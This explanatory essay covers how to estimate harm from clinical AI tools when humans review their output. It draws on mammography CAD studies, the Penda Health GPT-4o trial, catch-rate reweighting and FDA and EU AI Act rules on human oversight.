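Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms shows how far everyday practice can fall short of experiments. US regulators approved it in 1998. In 2002 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with it. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

Reader studies had given good reason to expect a benefit from computer-aided detection. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been judged normal. Thirty-one belonged to women who developed cancer before their next screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. They also recalled more healthy women, 16.9% without the software and 23.9% with it.

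*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined outcomes for 323,973 American women who had 625,625 screening mammograms between 2003 and 2009. About four fifths of the mammograms were read with computer-aided detection software. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed within a year.

| | With software | Without software |
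|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (95% confidence interval) | 85.3% (83.6 to 86.9) | 87.3% (84.5 to 89.7) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The software brought no measurable benefit and may have done harm. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that comparison because it covers only a subgroup and nobody assigned the software at random. A radiologist might have used it at one clinic and not at another, and the clinics may have served different groups of women.

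Lehman and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to the rarity of cancer. At best, the software would reveal one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. To benefit from that one correct mark, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. In the reader study, a quarter of the cases were cancers, so a mark was much more likely to be worth following.

Even a study of this size can't establish whether the software kept some women from getting an early diagnosis. Only 3,159 of the women had cancer, about five for every 1,000 mammograms. If the software lowered the share of cancers found by two percentage points, radiologists would miss one more cancer in every 10,000 mammograms. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the data are compatible with that drop and with no effect.

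Newer software seems to do better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists read every mammogram. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. This study wasn't randomised either, and finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that fewer women died. But the higher detection rate means the older result can't be applied to current software without a new test.

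### The Penda Health study

In the largest test of a language model in live care of those described here so far, the model checks the clinician rather than the reverse. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship do most of the work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the clinics' tool, AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background of every visit. A green mark means the model found no problems, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

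Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Over 11 weeks, the clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and those without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

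In the main period, from March 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits. Visits also took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

A clinician who took the tool's green mark to mean "correct" would often have been wrong. The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green mark, compared with 68% of those that ended with a red warning about treatment. For the choice of tests, the error rate was unrelated to the colour.

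#### What happened to the patients

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). More than 95% of those who answered said they felt better, even though more than half of visits contained a treatment error by the physicians' standard.

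Many of the illnesses probably cleared up whatever the clinician did. Some errors also do damage that a phone call can't detect, as when an unneeded antibiotic encourages resistant bacteria. Patients may even prefer some errors. Patients who the raters thought had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this reflects whether patients felt their wish for medicine had been met. If so, patients can't be relied on to catch this kind of mistake.

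The study was too small to rule out a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval, which doesn't account for each clinician seeing many patients, runs from about 1.1 percentage points fewer unwell patients with the tool to 0.1 points more. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference would need around 24,000 answered calls in each group. Only 38.5% of patients answered, so reaching that number would take more than 120,000 visits in total.

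#### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

During the first month, the tool had little effect. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, although only the AI group could see the warnings. Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues coached the clinicians, managers tracked how often each one left a red warning unresolved, and clinicians learned how they ranked against each other. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

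Treatment errors showed the same pattern, with a 4% reduction in the first month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching. However, a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the difference between the two periods was not quite statistically significant (p of about 0.07), and the reduction in test-related errors was slightly larger in the first month. Penda also fixed the software during that month, after finding that its warnings often arrived too late to be useful. The coaching probably helped, but a clinic that copied it without a fast system might see less improvement.

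The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested the opposite effect, a loss of skill. A tool that gives feedback only after the clinician has made a decision may leave her more practice than one that points things out first.

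### Why incident reports undercount

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. If the error rates of the main period held throughout, the physicians would have found treatment errors in about 21,000 visits. Most of those errors were surely harmless, but nobody could estimate the number of errors from 12 reports, even to the nearest order of magnitude.

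A report requires someone to notice that a patient is worse, suspect that the care was responsible and take the time to write it down. Penda may never have learned about patients who went to another hospital or recovered slowly at home. Errors that someone corrected often go unreported too. When the nurse phoned the junior doctor about the ten tablets, he changed the order, but both had other patients to see, so the error could easily have gone unreported.

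Errors from a language model are even harder to find this way, because the record rarely shows that anyone consulted one. If the junior doctor had asked a chatbot on his phone, the hospital's files would contain only his order. An investigator would attribute the overdose to tiredness or inexperience.

The difference between seven reports and five is well within chance, and even a large difference might only mean that staff watched the new tool more closely and so reported more.

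Reviewers concluded that the model's advice had caused no harm in any of the 12 cases, but had failed to prevent harm in three of the AI group's cases. In one of these, a pregnant woman received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months. The reviewers didn't count this as harm caused by the tool, since the clinician chose the drug. But a clinician who has come to expect a warning may check less carefully when none appears, as the students in the prescribing test did. Deciding whether that happened here would require knowing what the clinician would have prescribed without the tool.

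Two of the reports concerned deaths. One was of a young adult with chest pain who had seen a clinician in the group without the tool. A copy of the tool running silently in the background had raised several red warnings. The other was of an infant with a low oxygen level in the AI group, early in the study's first month, when the red warnings did not always appear on the screen. The model had recommended oxygen, but it isn't clear whether the clinician saw the recommendation. An investigator who looked only at the model's output would have found nothing wrong in either case.

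### What zero injuries proves

Suppose a hospital uses a model 3,000 times and finds no injuries. The true injury rate could still be above zero, because a rare event may simply not have happened yet. If each use has the same chance p of causing an injury, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

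(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 uses the bound is 0.1%, or one injury in 1,000 uses. The hospital's clean record is therefore compatible with up to 1,000 injuries over the next million uses. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 uses without an injury.

The rule assumes that the hospital notices every injury. If it notices only a share f of them, the bound becomes 3/(f × n). For example, if it notices one injury in ten, 3,000 uses without a reported injury give a bound of 1%.

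At Penda, none of the reports from 20,589 visits in the AI group described harm from the model's advice, so the upper bound on the rate of such harm is about 0.015% of visits. Penda handles 400,000 visits a year, so the model's advice could harm up to 58 patients a year without contradicting the study. If reports reveal only one case in ten, up to 580 patients a year could be harmed.

The bound also gives little information about the later steps between a model error and an injury. If the model was wrong in 6% of the 3,000 uses and users missed 30% of its errors, only 54 uncaught errors could have hurt anyone. With no injuries among those 54, the chance that an uncaught error causes an injury could still be as high as 5%.

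The Swedish ECG study had even fewer cases to work with. None of the 12 patients who received anticoagulants by mistake had a major bleed, but this is consistent with the drugs' usual risk. Lindow and colleagues put the rate of major bleeding at 2.9 to 4.3 per 100 patients a year. At that rate, 12 patients treated for a full year would have about 0.4 major bleeds in total, and the chance of seeing none would be 60% to 70%.

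Multiplying the rates at each step from error to injury gives a more useful estimate of harm than waiting for injuries. The study measured how many patients started the drug unnecessarily, and other research provides the bleeding rate. Together, these figures suggest roughly one major bleed a year for every 2,000 to 3,000 patients the software labels, assuming nobody corrects the mistake during that year. Some of those patients would have bled without the drug, so the number of bleeds it causes is smaller. Observing ten such bleeds would take 10 to 14 years of ECGs from the Swedish region.

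## Applying a harm estimate to different users

The Swedish ECG estimate came from one region's own software, doctors and patients. A hospital choosing a new tool rarely has anything so convenient. It may have an error rate from the manufacturer and a catch rate from a published study, in which other people read other cases. It can still use the published figure if it adjusts for those differences, which statisticians call *reweighting*. The procedure has seven steps:

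1. Name the users and the task. "Radiologists reading screening mammograms" is specific enough, but "clinicians" is not.
2. Group the users by measured skill at that task, and the cases by difficulty.
3. For each group and level of difficulty, take a catch rate from a study of similar people or measure one with planted errors.
4. Weight each group's result by the share of cases it will handle.
5. Add the later checks and the severity of each kind of error.
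6. Report a range, with the assumptions behind each end.
7. Once people are using the tool, check a sample of their decisions.

If w_g is the share of all cases that group g handles, and H_g is the group's expected number of injuries per question from the harm formula, the figure for the whole hospital is:

H = Σ_g w_g · H_g

The mix of tasks can matter as much as the mix of users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model's weighted average accuracy is about 84%. If only 20% resemble the first, it is about 62%.

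### A mammography example

Suppose a hypothetical tool suggests the wrong BI-RADS category for 5% of mammograms. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists misread 80.2% of mammograms after a wrong suggestion, and very experienced ones misread 54.5%. If very experienced radiologists read 80% of a clinic's mammograms and inexperienced ones read the rest, the share of all mammograms with an uncaught error is:

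5% × (0.8 × 54.5% + 0.2 × 80.2%) = 5% × 59.6% = 3.0%

| Who reads the mammograms | Misread after wrong advice | Share of all mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% very experienced, 20% inexperienced | 59.6% | 3.0% |
| 20% very experienced, 80% inexperienced | 75.1% | 3.8% |
| Nobody catches any errors | 100% | 5.0% |

The weights are each group's share of the mammograms read, not its share of the staff. If very experienced radiologists make up 80% of the staff but read only half of the mammograms, the figure is 3.4%.

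The 3.0% and 3.8% estimates may be too low because 24% of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, and people tend to check less when a tool is seldom wrong. If the mostly experienced staff misread 80% of these mammograms instead of 59.6%, their estimate would rise from 3.0% to 4.0%, above the table's 3.8% for the mostly inexperienced staff.

The low end of the range is uncertain too, because the experiment had only 27 readers. If its misreading rates were off by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, the 3.0% could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.7%.

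The published figures also average over easy and hard mammograms. Suppose the experiment used equal numbers of each, and the very experienced readers misread 40% of the easy ones and 69% of the hard ones after wrong advice. If four fifths of the tool's errors fall on hard mammograms, these readers would misread 63.2% of the mammograms it gets wrong, instead of the experiment's average of 54.5%.

#### Readings the advice did not cause

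The 3.0% includes shared errors, which the readers would have made without any advice. Dratsch's experiment can't separate these out, but a clinic can try different assumptions. This table shows the wrong readings that the tool's errors caused, as a share of all mammograms:

| Assumed accuracy without the tool | Mostly very experienced staff | Mostly inexperienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 80% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
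| Very experienced 80%, inexperienced 35% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

In the second row, the tool's errors cause less harm at the clinic with mostly inexperienced staff, because those readers would have misread most of the same mammograms anyway. That clinic still has more wrong readings in total. Its patients might benefit more from better staff training than from a more accurate tool, but only a test of the staff without the tool could show whether they would.

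Most of the wrong readings in this example follow correct suggestions from the tool. After correct suggestions, Dratsch's very experienced readers misread 17.7% of mammograms and the inexperienced ones misread 20.3%. At the clinic with mostly experienced staff, this means that 17.3% of all mammograms are also misread after a correct suggestion, so the tool's errors account for only about one wrong reading in seven. Many of the others are probably confusions between neighbouring categories that would not change a woman's care.

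#### From wrong readings to missed cancers

Suppose six women in 1,000 have cancer, and the tool's error rate and the readers' catch rate are the same for them as for everyone else. At the clinic with mostly experienced staff, the tool's errors would lead to at most 0.18 missed cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or about one in 5,600. If a second radiologist who has not seen the tool's suggestion catches half of these, the rate falls to about one in 11,000. If she sees the same wrong suggestion, she may catch far fewer.

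Nearly all of the clinic's 30 uncaught errors per 1,000 mammograms therefore concern women without cancer, for whom the usual harm is a needless recall. The clinic should report missed cancers and needless recalls separately. If it adds them together, a change in the tool that prevents three recalls and causes one missed cancer will look like an improvement.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't supply a catch rate for untested users because, as Zhao points out, weights can't replace observations from parts of the population that a study left out. If the untested group is small, a clinic can still set narrow limits on the rate of uncaught errors. Suppose radiographers, whom Dratsch's experiment did not include, read 10% of the clinic's mammograms, and radiologists in the original 80:20 mix read the rest. The radiographers might catch every error or none, so uncaught errors occur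 in between 2.7% and 3.2% of mammograms. If radiographers read all the mammograms, the range is 0% to 5%, so the clinic learns nothing new from the calculation.

A study that includes only a few people from the target group isn't much better. Suppose a study has 100 encounters with planted errors, 90 of them by residents and ten by specialists, but specialists handle 90% of the hospital's cases. Each specialist encounter then gets a weight of 9 and each resident encounter a weight of about 0.11. The usual formula for the information left after weighting is:

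effective number of encounters = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the result is about 12. The hospital would rely almost entirely on ten specialist encounters, even though the published report has a sample of 100.

Reweighting the catch rates of people who all saw identical answers also fails when users give the model different inputs. The clinic's readers all look at the same image as the tool, but participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, so the model's error rate changed along with the catch rate. Even prompt format can change the error rate. Zhao cites work by Sclar's group in which an older model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

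The catch rate may also depend on the tool itself. A hospital can't simply combine a catch rate from a tool that errs on 24% of cases with the error rate of one that errs on 5%, because people may treat the second tool differently and its errors may be harder to spot. Zhao describes an experiment by Zhou's group in which models adapted to follow instructions were right more often than earlier ones, but their wrong answers were more plausible. People overlooked some of the errors, especially on difficult questions.

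In all three situations, the hospital needs a new study with its own kind of users. Estimating one group's catch rate takes far fewer people than comparing two groups. If the true rate is about 60%, each person sees three planted errors, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, about 50 people are enough for a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points. If patients will use the tool, the patients in the study should type the questions themselves.

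### Checking the estimate in use

Once staff are using the tool, experts can reread a random sample of cases and compare the tool's answer, the user's decision and the correct answer. If the true rate of uncaught errors is 3.0%, a sample of 1,000 mammograms would contain about 30, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. That is enough to tell 3% from 5%, but the clinic would need several thousand mammograms to distinguish its two staffing mixes, at 3.0% and 3.8%.

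Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the count over time, because a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift to cases that clinicians also get wrong. They call this *complementarity drift*. They suggest that hospitals send disagreements between clinician and model to an independent second clinician, and name people who have the authority to pause the tool and must order a new audit after any major update. Buyers would also have to secure the right to the tool's logs in the purchase contract, because without them nobody can later establish what the tool advised.

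### Testing outputs, testing users and stating a specific claim

Testing outputs alone is cheap and lets a buyer compare 20 models on the same cases. It treats every model error as uncaught, which gives the highest possible rate of uncaught errors for the mammography clinic. But it can underestimate errors among the public, since users in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone.

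Output tests can also be a poor guide to how often errors will occur. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use, and illustrates the difference with Adams's study of IBM software. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of these prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a benchmark of difficult cases may reveal many errors that a hospital's staff will almost never encounter.

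Trials with real users avoid both problems, but they are slow and expensive. The models in the Oxford trial were out of date by the time the results appeared, and even the Penda study was too small to settle whether patients did better. A trial's results also describe only the people who took part, so a hospital with different staff has to reweight them or run another trial. Requiring a trial for every update would probably keep some useful improvements from patients.

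Zhao argues that evaluators should state reliability for specified users and conditions instead of giving a model one general score. The idea comes from software engineering, where two people can see different failure rates from the same program because they use it differently. Evaluators first describe who will use the system, what they will ask and how often. They then define what counts as a failure, estimate how often it happens and state how uncertain the estimate is.

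Zhao's example is a hypothetical model that answers customers' questions about disputed bills. A serious failure might be materially wrong advice, a leak of private account details or a false report that the dispute is over. The company will accept the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the model, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. If the estimate stayed at 1.8% and the conversations were independent, the company would need to test roughly 1,400 of them to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

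The company's record would also include a review date and list the changes that require a new assessment, such as a new model version, different instructions, a different group of customers or a new scoring method. A hospital could use the same format to notice when it was relying on figures for a version it no longer used.

Zhao presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated the whole method. Zhao also acknowledges that reliability differs from safety. A model that often makes harmless mistakes is unreliable but not dangerous, while a low average failure rate can include a few deaths. The billing example scores only the conversation, not what the customer does next. To estimate harm, a hospital would have to count a failure when the user acts on wrong advice, and it can measure that only by observing users.

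#### Deciding when a user study is necessary

Output tests and user studies answer different questions, and a hospital doesn't always need both. If e is the tool's error rate and T is the highest rate of uncaught errors the hospital will tolerate, users have to catch at least this share of the errors:

required catch rate = 1 − T / e

The mammography tool's error rate, e, is 5%. If the clinic would tolerate harm at that rate, readers don't need to catch any errors, and the output test is enough. If it would tolerate only 1%, readers would have to catch 80% of the errors. Even the very experienced readers in Dratsch's study got only 45.5% right after wrong advice, so the clinic could reject the tool without a new study.

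If the limit is 3.5%, readers have to catch 30% of the tool's errors. By Dratsch's figures, the mostly experienced staff would catch about 40% and the mostly inexperienced staff about 25%, so only the first clinic could use the tool. Both rates are close enough to 30% that a study of each clinic's own readers would be worth the money.

It seems most sensible for hospitals to eliminate bad tools cheaply with output tests and save user studies for cases where the decision depends on how often users catch errors. Tools for the public will nearly always need a user study, because a test on complete, well-written cases doesn't even measure the tool's error rate on the descriptions the public would give it.

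### Human review in regulation

Amoei and colleagues argue that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether that oversight is working. The main rules for medical software support this criticism, although some come closer than others to giving that explanation.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its explanatory material splits the probability into the chance of a hazardous situation and the chance that it causes harm. If the hazardous situation is a user acting on wrong advice, the user's catch rate belongs in the calculation, but the standard doesn't set a minimum for it.

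The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, with safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. A label telling doctors to check every answer therefore falls in the lowest-ranked group. Manufacturers must verify that their measures work, so a company that relies on doctors' checks to make its tool safe should have evidence that doctors catch the errors. Manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse, which should include overreliance, given three decades of research on automation bias.

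#### American guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress has excluded software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must use ordinary medical information, and must support the professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let her review the basis for its advice independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the advice.

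A mammography tool is a medical device because it analyses images, even if radiologists check its results carefully. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can fall outside device regulation, provided the doctor can review the basis for the warning.

FDA recommends giving the professional a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the data behind it, the results of validation studies and anything missing from the patient's information. In some cases, developers may need to test whether their design achieves this. FDA doesn't ask in this guidance for the share of software errors that professionals catch. People also may not review advice even when they can. The students in Lyell's study could check a drug reference on the same screen, yet they still followed most of the false alerts.

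The guidance says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its output. National Law Review reports that FDA moved most of its discussion of time pressure to this criterion in the 2026 version. But the rule applies to the urgency of the task the software is meant for. Choosing a daily digoxin dose isn't usually urgent, so the rule probably wouldn't cover a junior doctor who has no time to check because six patients are waiting.

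Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. But FDA does not enforce its requirements for every such product.

#### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which addresses differences between users more directly. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges in the paper that some users may not recognise wrong outputs and may rely on them to their detriment. FDA also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive.

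The FDA is considering a framework that rates a tool by how much it directs or takes action and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Diagnostic tests and measurements might get a higher consequence rating because users often can't verify them. Manufacturers would test the finished product, not just the model inside it, first on benchmarks and then under more realistic conditions.

Many of the options for the realistic stage would not measure a catch rate. Manufacturers could rerun old cases, have clinicians judge the answers, or use a "shadow deployment", in which the tool runs without affecting care. A trial could measure what users do with the tool's errors, but FDA lists trials as the most demanding option, not as a general requirement. The methods suggested for monitoring after launch, such as repeating the benchmark or having clinicians review a sample of inputs and outputs,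 also wouldn't reveal that users had stopped checking unless someone recorded what users decided.

None of this is policy yet, and the FDA says its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, and that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

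#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

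Competence and authority are sensible requirements, since a nurse who spots an overdose but can't stop the order hasn't protected anyone. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that users must catch, and awareness is a weak substitute for one. The physicians in Qazi's study had all completed AI training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a more definite safeguard than awareness, although two people comparing the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake.

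### Questions to ask when human review is the safeguard

Anyone who hears that a tool is safe because a person reviews its answers can ask:

- **Who are the reviewers?** Evidence from specialists says little about trainees, and almost nothing about patients.
- **What share of the tool's errors do they catch?** The answer should come from their final decisions, with the share of correct advice they reject alongside it.
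- **Were the test errors realistic?** They should resemble the tool's own mistakes, including omissions, and should be about as rare as in normal use.
- **How do the reviewers perform without the tool?** Otherwise nobody can separate the harm it adds from mistakes they would have made anyway.
- **Can they act on their doubts?** They need time to check, a source other than the tool and the authority to overrule it.
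- **Is the tool still acceptable if they catch fewer errors than expected?** Use the bottom of the confidence interval, or zero if there is no study.
- **Who will measure the catch rate again?** An update to the tool, a change of staff or a heavier workload can make the old figure useless.
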